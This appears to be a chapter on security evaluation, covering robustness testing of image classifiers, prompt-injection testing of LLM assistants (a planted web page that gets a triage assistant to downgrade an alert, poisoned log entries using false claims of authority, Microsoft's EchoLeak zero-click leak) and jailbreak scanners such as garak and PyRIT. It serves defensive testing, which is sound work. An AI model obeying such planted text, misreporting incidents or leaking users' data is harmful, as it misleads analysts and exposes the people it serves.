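| JPEG compression | Wrong surrogate | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps far too small, dead end | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

With 100 images, each image accounts for one percentage point, so the difference between 2% and 3% is not meaningful, but sampling error could not explain a fall from 95% to 1%. The paper's text gives the repaired result for JPEG compression as 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images. Its results table gives the figure as the fraction 0.01, or 1%.

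A tester who ran both versions of APGD and kept the lower result would have estimated robustness roughly correctly for four of the seven defences: distillation, ensemble diversity, the detector and deep neural rejection. For the other three, the tester would still have greatly overestimated it. APGD did not average over the noise in k-WTA and the random transformations, and it could attack JPEG compression only through a surrogate.

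Running only one version of APGD would have been riskier. With cross-entropy, it ran into the same softmax problem as the original attack on distillation and reported 99%. DLR avoids softmax but did badly on deep neural rejection, because that defence's scores tend to be nearly equal and the loss therefore divided by a number close to zero.

To check that the indicators don't go off for every model, Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% and 48% respectively, and neither test triggered a warning. Ensemble diversity had also scored 48% in its original test, but every image in that test triggered the warning for too few steps, and a longer attack reduced the score to zero.

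The same checks work outside image classification. MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, had a robust accuracy of 26%, but the attack had unusable gradients and discarded successes for 12% of the programs, so the real figure is probably lower. A linear detector of Android malware produced no warnings. Its gradient is the same everywhere, as in the two-value classifier, so an attack is unlikely to move in the wrong direction.

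### Six more models with warnings

Pintor and colleagues then used APGD to test six more recent models, most available through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy ranged from 47% to 90%. All six models triggered the warning for bad local minima, because the attack failed on at least two of the ten images checked for each model, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

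Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a judgement about the tests and doesn't show that the models are broken. They did not repair these attacks, so the models may be about as robust as their developers reported. The threshold is also strict, since one failure in ten images triggers the warning, and the repaired k-WTA test triggered it too. The highest result, 90%, is the most suspicious because the unlimited attack on that model failed on all ten images, as it had for distillation before the repair.

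A tester who gets a warning therefore has more work before reporting a weakness or a strength. Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a few images before the main attack, because faulty gradients would waste the whole run. The tester then runs the attack, looks for discarded successes, unfinished searches and failures on the real system, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails but produces no warning, the tester runs the version with no budget.

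### AttackBench and the choice of library

The indicators check whether a single attack ran properly. AttackBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, compares attacks with one another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench's results for 102 attacks on nine neural networks. Many of these are implementations of the same attacks in different libraries, and the benchmark's website gives the number of distinct attacks as 20.

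*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives every attack the same query budget of 2,000 passes through the network per image. This counts both the forward passes that compute an answer and the backward passes that compute a gradient. Limiting the number of steps would be less fair, because some attacks use several passes per step. The benchmark also records the best image found during the attack, even if the attack's own code would have discarded it.

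The main score is called optimality, and it depends on the area under the security evaluation curve. A strong attack lowers robust accuracy at small budgets, which leaves less area under the curve. The benchmark's authors combine the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image into a "best attack", and define an attack's optimality as

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings robust accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the curves of the attack and the best attack, up to ε₀.

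For example, the two-value classifier's four inputs flip at changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so ε₀ is 0.4, ρ is 1 and A* is the average of the four changes, 0.25. Suppose a weaker attack needs changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the first three inputs and fails on the last. The failure counts as 0.4, the end of the curve, so A is 0.325. The optimality is (0.4 − 0.325) / (0.4 − 0.25) = 50%.

The optimality score is relative to the best attack anyone has tried. If the weaker attack were the only one in the benchmark, its optimality would be 100%. For the two-value classifier, the true smallest changes are easy to calculate. For a deep network they are usually unknown, so an optimality of 98% means that an attack nearly matches its competitors, and all of them may be missing smaller changes. If someone submits a better attack, the benchmark recalculates the older scores and some of them will fall.

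APGD's results show how much the choice of library can matter. On CIFAR-10, its optimality for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, was 90.9% in AdvLib (Adversarial Library, which SecML-Torch can also call) and 26% in ART. *Evaluating the Evaluators* doesn't mention that this gap is specific to the L1 norm. The gap was smaller but still substantial for the L∞ norm, with scores of 97.5% and 77.5%.

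Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts APGD from five random points by default, whereas AdvLib starts from one. The extra starts used up the passes before the attack could look for smaller changes. This default is a poor choice under a tight query budget, but it could be harmless or even helpful for a tester without one. The original code can also be a poor choice. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, APGD's original code scored 39.1% and AdvLib's 97%, and the two used different losses.

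The benchmark also found ordinary bugs, including attacks that crashed in Foolbox and Torchattacks. Foolbox's BB attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the L1 norm, even with no limit on the size of the change, which suggests that the attack itself was failing.

Two of AttackBench's authors wrote AdvLib, and others developed some of the top-ranked attacks, so they have an interest in the ranking. But their code is public, and other developers can submit attacks. The later conference version, *AttackBench* (2025), recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the ones researchers normally use.

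### Whether the libraries have been repaired

At least one of the four libraries that Pintor and colleagues criticised still discards successful adversarial images. The PGD code in Torchattacks' documentation updates the image in a loop and returns the last one, without checking whether an earlier one fooled the model. It runs ten steps by default, the same number that made the ensemble diversity defence look robust.

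It is less clear whether the other three libraries still have the fault, which was in ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and CleverHans 4.0.0. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page lists no fixes in that version, but ART's developers could have corrected the fault in an earlier release. A correction would also take time to reach users. Version 1.20.1 accounts for only 63% of ART's downloads in the quarter covered by pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page.

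Testers don't have to wait for a new release, because they can wrap the attack in a few lines of code that check the model's label at every step and save the best image, as AttackBench does. They can also run the same attack in more than one library. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* tutorial runs PGD in SecML-Torch's own code, Foolbox and AdvLib. If the results differ by much with the same settings, the tester should find out why before reporting any of them.

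### Upper bounds, clean reports and certificates

A successful attack produces an altered image that proves the model is vulnerable, even if the search that found it was slow or badly configured. Anyone can check the image by measuring the change and running the model. If an attack fails, we know only that this search found nothing, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower. For this reason, RobustBench's developers ask for the best known robust accuracy of each model, as their description on Ecosyste.ms explains, and welcome adaptive attacks that lower the figure from their automated test.

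In penetration testing, too, a clean report means only that a particular team found no way in within the agreed scope and time. Pintor and colleagues make a similar comparison with software testing, which can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. An attack that triggers none of their indicators may still be weaker than another attack.

But a clean result is usually harder to interpret for a model than for a server. A penetration tester can often rule out a known flaw by confirming that the server runs a corrected version of the software. There is no list of all the altered images that might fool a classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set most of them to any of 17 brightness levels, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. PGD tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them. The percentage in the report on a model also depends as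 much on the attack as on the model, though it can look like a measurement of the model alone. A client should ask for the number of steps, the loss, the library and its version, and the results of the indicators.

**Certified robustness** provides the missing lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's label for a given input. The earlier calculation of the two-value classifier's smallest L∞ changes is such a proof, since it shows that an input with a margin of 0.3 is safe from any change smaller than 0.1. For a set of test inputs,

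certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

where certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly with a certificate for that budget. At a budget of 0.15, both bounds are 75% for the two-value classifier if the attack runs long enough, so the true figure is known exactly. Deep networks are much harder to certify, and there is often a gap between the bounds. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and take a vote, and its certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

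A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it specifies. PyUp's release notes for ART describe Shadow Attack, which makes large but natural-looking changes to an image and can cause a certified classifier to issue a certificate for a wrong label. The certificate may be mathematically correct even though the label is wrong, because it guarantees only that small changes to the altered image would not change that label.

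## A security assistant misled by a planted document: what counts as a successful test

An evasion attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes, which is easy to check. Success is harder to define for an assistant that reads documents and advises people, because many different answers can be acceptable. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a definition and illustrate it with an invented example from a security operations centre, where a company's analysts watch for intrusions.

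The centre uses a language model to triage alerts, or sort them by urgency. The assistant summarises logs, looks up reports on known threats, recommends a severity level and drafts notes for the analysts. It can also update tickets, the records of each incident, but a person has to approve any destructive action. An intruder puts up a web page that looks like an ordinary software-update page but includes text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant opens the page while investigating a serious alert, follows the text as an instruction and downgrades the incident.

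The intruder could do this without breaking into the assistant's server, stealing an analyst's account or altering a database. A tester who looked only for unauthorised access would have nothing to report, even though the assistant failed at the job the company installed it to do.

### A definition with four requirements

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define penetration of such a system as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model. AI-governed behaviour is anything a learned model materially shapes, such as a summary, a ranking or a change to a ticket. An operational objective is a result the system should deliver even under attack.

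A finding therefore needs a threat model, a path the attacker could feasibly take, behaviour the tester can observe, and a violated objective. In the example, the attacker is an outsider who has no login and cannot see the assistant's instructions or change the model, but can write things the assistant will read, including web pages, email headers and file names. An attack that required editing the model's parameters would not count under this threat model, though it might if the threat model assumed the attacker had already taken over the company's store of models.

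The proposed workflow has six steps.

| Step | In the triage example |
|---|---|
| Define the objective | No downgrade, closure or omission of a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
| Map the behaviour that affects it | Summaries, choice of evidence, severity recommendations, ticket updates |
| Find where an attacker can influence that behaviour | Logs, web pages, email headers, ticket comments |
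| Define failure | Severity falls below the level for escalation, the summary omits signs of intrusion, or the assistant recommends closing the case |
| Run scenarios | Process the same alert with and without the planted page, many times |
| Report the evidence | Connect the planted text to the failure, with the success rate and the conditions |

In the fourth step, the team writes down the failure criteria, which ATLAS leaves to the tester. Because the team does this before the test, it cannot decide afterwards that an odd sentence in a summary was a success.

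The runs without the planted page are a control, because language models misjudge some alerts even without an attack. Suppose the assistant downgrades the incident in 3 of 60 runs without the page and 5 of 60 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the tester has evidence that the assistant is unreliable but hardly any that the attack worked.

Many errors do not count as penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues exclude clumsy wording, invented details that do not affect escalation, and severity ratings that an analyst dislikes but the escalation policy allows. A serious mistake that no attacker induced is a quality problem for the people who maintain the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also describe two intermediate results. In "conditional penetration", the attack works only in certain configurations, for instance when the assistant may open outside web pages. In "behavioral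 susceptibility", the attacker changes what the system does without violating an objective. The published evidence on the Proofpoint filter probably shows behavioral susceptibility, since Pearce and Landers showed that chosen words improved an email's score but did not report how many emails were delivered.

### Who sets the objective

The system's owner will usually write the objective, so the owner has some control over what the test can find. An owner who wants a clean report could specify only that the assistant must never close a ticket by itself, and then an assistant that wrote a misleading summary would pass. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are partly value judgements and call for research on how to specify them, but they do not explain who should settle a disagreement. At a minimum, the tester and the analysts who rely on the assistant should agree on the objective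 before the test, and the report should include it in full.

The objective set by Allahbakhsh and colleagues permits a downgrade if there is sufficient evidence and an analyst confirms it. This leaves a gap, since an analyst who reads only the assistant's summary may confirm the downgrade because the summary left out the signs of intrusion. Whether this violates the objective depends on what "sufficient" means. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count it as an indirect violation, because the assistant shaped a person's decision and they treat human review as a safeguard that can fail. That is sensible, but a full test then needs real analysts working under normal time pressure, which costs far more than running prompts.

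Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses a narrower criterion. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. The rating is important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. Attacks that only manipulate the model's output are listed separately and get neither rating. If the triage assistant changes the ticket itself, the attack arguably involves a privileged action. If the assistant writes a misleading note and the analyst changes the ticket, the same attack might get no rating. The intrusion goes unnoticed either way, so the broader definition handles this case better.

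In practice, the distinction is less clear. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity, in which hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate summaries and lead users into harmful actions. According to the entry, an attacker could also obtain information through the flaw, so it is unclear whether a misleading summary would have been enough on its own. In its 2026 bounty rules for Copilot, Microsoft asks researchers to explain how they expect the system to behave, which is close to asking for an objective.

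### How far the word "penetration" can stretch

Allahbakhsh and colleagues' examples include recommender systems and the coordinated manipulation of rankings. If such manipulation counts as penetration, a restaurant owner who buys fake reviews has penetrated the review site. Most people would call this fraud, and a client who pays for a penetration test expects to learn whether someone can get in. A report that claims "penetration in 40 of 60 trials" could refer to stolen files or misleading notes. Using the word does little harm if the same sentence states the consequence.

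The definition is also too narrow. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but their wording requires AI-governed behaviour. Jamieson O'Reilly found credentials in the settings files of exposed OpenClaw agents without needing the agents' models to do anything. Any penetration tester would report that, but the definition, read literally, excludes it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist elsewhere that conventional testing remains necessary, so testers would do better to use both a criterion for unauthorised access and one for induced behaviour.

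### An experiment with planted log entries

No experiments support the proposal. Testers can still use it as a checklist, because most of its parts come from ordinary penetration testing, but nobody has shown that two teams who follow it would reach the same verdict on the same system. It also provides no evidence of how often the triage attack would work. The threat model is at least plausible, since *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) mentions malware samples containing text meant to manipulate AI-assisted analysis, though it describes attacks on alert triage as prospective.

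The closest experiment is in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse artificial security logs. Attacks add the attacker's own text to such logs, because the logs record details the attacker supplies, such as the username in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in 120 malicious entries at a time and counted how often the model classified them as benign.

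Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked. Text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority worked on 68% of the entries when there was no defence, and on 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. Adding a fixed list of permitted answers to that defence raised the attack's success rate to 33%.

Summaries were more vulnerable, and one type of planted text corrupted 96% of them when there was no defence. The corrupted summaries rarely labelled the entry "benign" explicitly. They usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A tester who checked only for explicit labels would have missed nearly all of these successful attacks, which is a good argument for including omissions in the failure criteria.

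None of the 48 conditions was a control without planted text. However, one type of attack failed in every condition, so the model would probably have made few such errors without planted text. The results come from one old model and no human analysts took part, so the percentages don't reliably indicate how a current assistant would perform. The differences between types of attack are more useful because they show how misleading it can be to test only one type.

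### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Word. An outsider could make Copilot leak a user's confidential data by sending that user an email. The user did not have to click on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

Copilot failed to keep an outsider's text separate from the user's private information. It searched with the user's permissions and gave the model the outsider's email together with internal material. The model followed instructions in the email, and private data leaked through its answer. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its controls on outgoing data.

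The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. It then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot began removing some links and images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options restore part of the boundary, but Copilot is less useful if it cannot read a customer's email.

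These changes do not teach the model to recognise which text it should obey. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft uses deterministic defences to block known routes for data to leave. A tester can check that a route is blocked by repeating the original attack, much as they would check a conventional patch.

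The triage assistant is harder to protect in this way because the harm comes from its advice, which has to reach the analyst. The company could enforce a rule outside the model that no ticket may fall below the severity set by the detection software until an analyst has read the original alert. This would stop automatic downgrades, but a misleading summary could still make the analyst less careful.

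Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711, even though the flaw was in a hosted service. The record at GCVE (2025) contains two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. More than half of the gap comes from the "scope" field, which indicates whether the damage extends beyond the security authority of the flawed component. Although the attack had been completely demonstrated, Microsoft scored the damage as crossing that boundary and the National Vulnerability Database did not.

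Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but it was a demonstration on a real product. The CVE record lists no exploitation, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is good evidence that planted text can defeat a major product's defences. It doesn't show that testers need a new definition of penetration, because an outsider could obtain confidential data, which already counts as success under the older definition. The triage example makes a better case for a new definition.

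### The comparison with SQL injection

EchoLeak and the triage attack both depend on a model following instructions in text it should only have read. Security specialists often compare this with SQL injection, and many therefore expect a similar fix. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it encourages this expectation.

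A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the entry, so no entry can become a command. A language model has no equivalent step. It receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. A label such as "the following is only data" is more text in the same sequence, so it can make an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out.

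David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he expects some of this risk to remain in language models. He recommends limiting the damage, and favours lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Copilot could not have read internal files while handling an outsider's email. The rule would restrict the triage assistant more, letting it advise but never change a ticket, because attackers write part of almost everything it reads.

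*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) defends the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. Like Vassilev and colleagues, it traces both attacks to a single channel that carries commands and data. It accepts that parameterised queries do not transfer directly, since SQL has a grammar that lets a database tell commands from data, and ordinary language has no such grammar. But it still draws a lesson from SQL injection, that developers should enforce the separation outside the model.

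Other researchers have tried to build the separation into the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ, in which instructions and data go into separate channels and developers train the model to follow only the instructions. A company that rents a model through an online service may be unable to do this because it cannot retrain the model or change how the model takes in text.

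The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. David C also limits his claim about the missing boundary to current models. The two sides still dispute whether a future design could separate instructions from data in language models, as parameterised queries did for databases. A tester in 2026 should assume that a reworded prompt or a new filter has only lowered an attack's success rate, and should measure by how much.

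Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect the triage assistant. Its job is to weigh evidence, so a log entry should affect its verdict, whereas a value in a parameterised query must not alter the command. An attacker can plant a false statement instead of an instruction, for example that the suspicious activity is part of a scheduled test. The assistant can believe this without mistaking data for a command. The false claims of authority that worked so well for Pandey and Bhujang were partly of this kind. Testers should therefore plant false evidence as well as instructions, and check whether the assistant compares it with other sources.

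### What 60 failed attempts show

Suppose a tester runs the triage scenario 60 times and the assistant escalates the incident every time. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. For n failures in a row, the bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 5% here. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

The bound matters because an attacker may be able to try more often than the tester did. If the true success rate is 2%, a tester has about a 30% chance of seeing no successes in 60 independent trials (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Planting text in a log takes almost no effort, so 100 attempts is a modest number.

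Companies that pay for reports of flaws often want more reliable results. OpenAI's safety programme, launched in March, requires prompt injections that hijack a user's agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold is a reasonable way to limit how many reports staff have to investigate, but it would be a poor standard for a security test because it would exclude an attack that succeeds 2% of the time. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend weighing the success rate against the severity of the consequence, and leave the exact standard of evidence to future research.

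All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real attempts often are not. Suppose the planted page works every time on 2% of the kinds of alert the assistant handles, and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but an attacker whose intrusion always triggers the same kind of alert has the same 2% chance of success after 100 attempts as after one. An attacker who can observe the results will reword the text after each failure, so later attempts may do better. Analysts may also notice the failures and block the source.

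A test can look more thorough than it was if its trials are not independent. The 60 trials might consist of six planted documents with ten runs each. If the tester sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, the ten runs of each document may be nearly identical. The tester then has closer to six trials than 60, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 39%. Even that bound holds only if the six documents are a random sample of what an attacker might write. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, all 120 attempts with blunt orders failed, which gives an upper bound of about 2.5% for that type of text, but false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time on the same model.

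A report should therefore record how the tester produced the number. The conditions that Allahbakhsh and colleagues want recorded for each trial include the versions of the model and its instructions, the temperature, the alert, the retrieved documents, the assistant's tool permissions, its output and the final state of the ticket. The report should also give the total number of trials, the results of the control runs, the number of different documents and the number of runs for each. Dates are useful too, because the provider of a hosted model may update it during a test.

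Calculating the success rate for each document can change the conclusion. Suppose a tester tries 20 planted pages with ten runs each, and the assistant downgrades the incident in 9 of these 200 runs and in none of 200 control runs. The overall success rate is 4.5%, which a manager might accept. But if eight of the nine successes came from one page, that page worked in eight of its ten runs, and an attacker who found it would have little reason to use another.

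## Scanning language models with garak and PyRIT, and what fixed test sets miss

Running 60 trials with planted documents and reading every answer takes a tester hours, and it covers only one kind of attack. Testers also use programs that send a language model hundreds or thousands of hostile prompts and grade the answers automatically. Two of the best known are garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft. Both produce an attack success rate, which here usually means the share of attempts that succeeded. That rate depends on the model, the prompts the tool sends, and how accurately the tool grades the answers.

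### From attack prompt to score

One of garak's tests checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, as language models sometimes do when writing code. An attacker can register the missing name, publish malware under it and wait for people to install it. garak asks the model under test, called the target, to write code. A program then picks the package names out of the target's answer and looks them up in a public registry such as PyPI. If a name is missing, the program records a success for the attacker. garak repeats this with other requests and reports the share of attempts that succeeded.

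In *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), a probe supplies the prompts and a detector grades the answers. Other researchers call the grader a judge or an evaluator, particularly when it is itself a language model. Few detectors can check answers against a source as reliable as a registry. To decide whether a jailbreak worked, some garak detectors search the answer for phrases that a jailbroken model tends to use. This is fast and easy to check, but a model can comply without using the phrases. garak also uses classifiers trained to recognise toxic text and misleading claims.

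Other components, called buffs, alter the prompts by paraphrasing them, encoding them or translating them into another language and back. The target can be a bare model or a finished application. According to its PyPI page, garak now has more than 190 probes.

Each run produces a log of every prompt and answer, a shorter "hitlog" of the attacks that appeared to succeed, and a summary that opens in a web browser. The user can group the summary's results, for instance by the ten main risks for language model applications listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the headline results depend on the grouping. The summary leaves out individual failures, as *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) points out, so a tester has to open the log to check the grading.

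PyRIT, which Microsoft (2024) released in February 2024, is more a construction kit than a ready-made scan. Microsoft's *Architecture* guide compares its components to Lego bricks. They include prompts, targets, converters that change a prompt's form, scorers that grade the answers, and attacks that connect the rest. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal a secret discount code. The tester gives a second language model the goal of obtaining the code. This attacker model writes a message, a converter might translate it, the chatbot replies, and a scorer decides whether the reply contains the code. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the reply and tries another approach, until the scorer reports a success or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

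Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* that the scorer in such a conversation both evaluates the responses and determines whether the attack continues. A false alarm on the third message therefore adds a wrong success to the total and ends a conversation that might have produced a real leak on the fifth.

PyRIT's scorers can return a yes or no, a category or a rating on a scale, and testers can combine them. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes one combination that counts an attack as successful only if the answer is not a refusal and a judge finds violent content in it. The developers recommend human review for new or ambiguous cases, and testing through the same interface that customers use, since a tester who connects directly to a model may be attacking the wrong version of it.

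### How a model scan differs from a network scan

Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets to machines and analyses the responses. Both tools work through a long list of checks without much supervision. But a vulnerability scanner usually only infers a flaw from a version number, whereas garak carries out the attack and saves the model's answer for a person to read, which makes its positive findings closer to those of a penetration test. When garak finds nothing, that is weaker evidence than a clean result from a network scanner, because no version number can confirm that a model which refuses one jailbreak prompt will also refuse a reworded one.

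Keyword detectors, like the signatures in older antivirus programs, match known patterns and miss anything that looks different. But a signature in a network scan describes the flaw, while one in a model scan describes what a successful attack is expected to look like, so a detector can miss a success that any reader would recognise.

### Four scanners, four different answers

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts in total. Each scanner used its own attacks and its own judges. The table shows the reported jailbreak success rates in per cent.

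| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73 | 39 | 59 | 55 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51 | 45 | 47 | 49 |
| Giskard | 90 | 57 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 9 |

For Command R, the rate ranged from 8% to 73%. PyRIT had the most success against Mistral Small, while the other three scanners had the most success against Command R. A buyer who compared one vendor's PyRIT result with another vendor's garak result would therefore learn almost nothing about which model was safer.

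Garak's high rates may partly reflect good attacks, as Brokman and colleagues suggest, but they also found many grading errors when they labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. In garak's worst case, the judge misclassified 37% of attacks. PyRIT's judges, which are language models, did best. Some of the published error margins are as low as 0.01%, which is hard to believe because about 1,000 labels covered 40 combinations of attack type and model. With around 25 answers for each combination, a single error would be 4%.

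One keyword judge treated any answer containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon. A language model used as a judge classified an answer as a refusal because it contained one, even though the answer also gave the forbidden advice.

These versions are old, and later comparisons are more favourable to the tools. *GreyZone* (2026) ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam on 46 scenarios involving agents, three times each. It judged every tool by the same check for specific policy violations, such as the disclosure of three protected facts. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25%), and DeepTeam in 29 (21%). A gap of six runs could easily be chance. Dreadnode's score ranged from 8.5 to 12.5 points out of 46 across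 repetitions, a wider spread than the average difference between most of the tools.

The four tools probably agreed because they were given the same targets, goals and grading. Their agreement doesn't mean they found everything. About three quarters of the runs failed under the settings and interaction limits the researchers chose.

### When the judge is wrong

In 2026, Erez, Hofman and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2024 comparison, examined garak's grading again. In *When Scanners Lie*, they ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, then graded the answers twice, once with garak's own detectors and once with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

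Disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, as a referee. Across the 22 categories, garak's detectors matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. Garak's detector was right about only 21% of answers to requests to write malware, and only 2% for misleading claims. Reversing its verdicts on misleading claims would make them 98% accurate, so the detector and the referee were presumably using different definitions of success. For controversial topics, neither grader did much better than guessing, which suggests that the category is badly defined.

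The referee is not always more reliable than garak's detector. On invented packages, the detector agreed with the referee 90% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 96% of the time. But the referee was given only the test's goal, the prompt and the answer, without access to a package registry, so some of the detector's apparent errors may have been the referee's.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, provides figures for working out what such errors do to a success rate. Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. One was a classifier trained for this task, from the HarmBench benchmark, and the others were small general-purpose models with instructions to grade. If s is the true success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, then

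reported rate = s × r + (1 − s) × f

Gao's results imply that 270 of the 596 answers were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The next table shows what each judge would report for those answers and for a better defended model with a true rate of 2%, if r and f stayed the same.

| Judge | r | f | Reported when the true rate is 45% | Reported when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 18% |
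| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 0.7% |

If a tester sends the better defended model 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed, the HarmBench classifier catches 19 or 20 of them but also flags about 156 of the 980 failures. The tester then reports a success rate of 18%, nearly nine times the true figure. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the tester reports 1.3%. This looks close to the true 2%, but mostly by luck, because the judge misses more than 16 of the real successes and its nine false alarms partly offset those misses.

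Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For the HarmBench classifier this turns 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it turns 36% into 29%, which is further from the truth, because that judge's main fault is missing successes. (Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix this.) Solving the equation for s corrects both kinds of error:

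s = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

This works only if the tester knows r and f for the answers being judged. At a reported rate of 17.6%, an f of 16% gives a true rate of about 2%, but an f of 14% gives more than 4%. When few attacks succeed, a small error in f can double the estimate.

Error rates measured on one set of answers often don't carry over to another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that a first judge had marked as harmful. By their count, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model.

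The title overstates the problem for ordinary scans. Schwinn and colleagues left out the answers that their first judge had passed as safe. Most of these were probably plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. Their figures therefore describe the doubtful cases, although those cases determine the result when a model is well defended.

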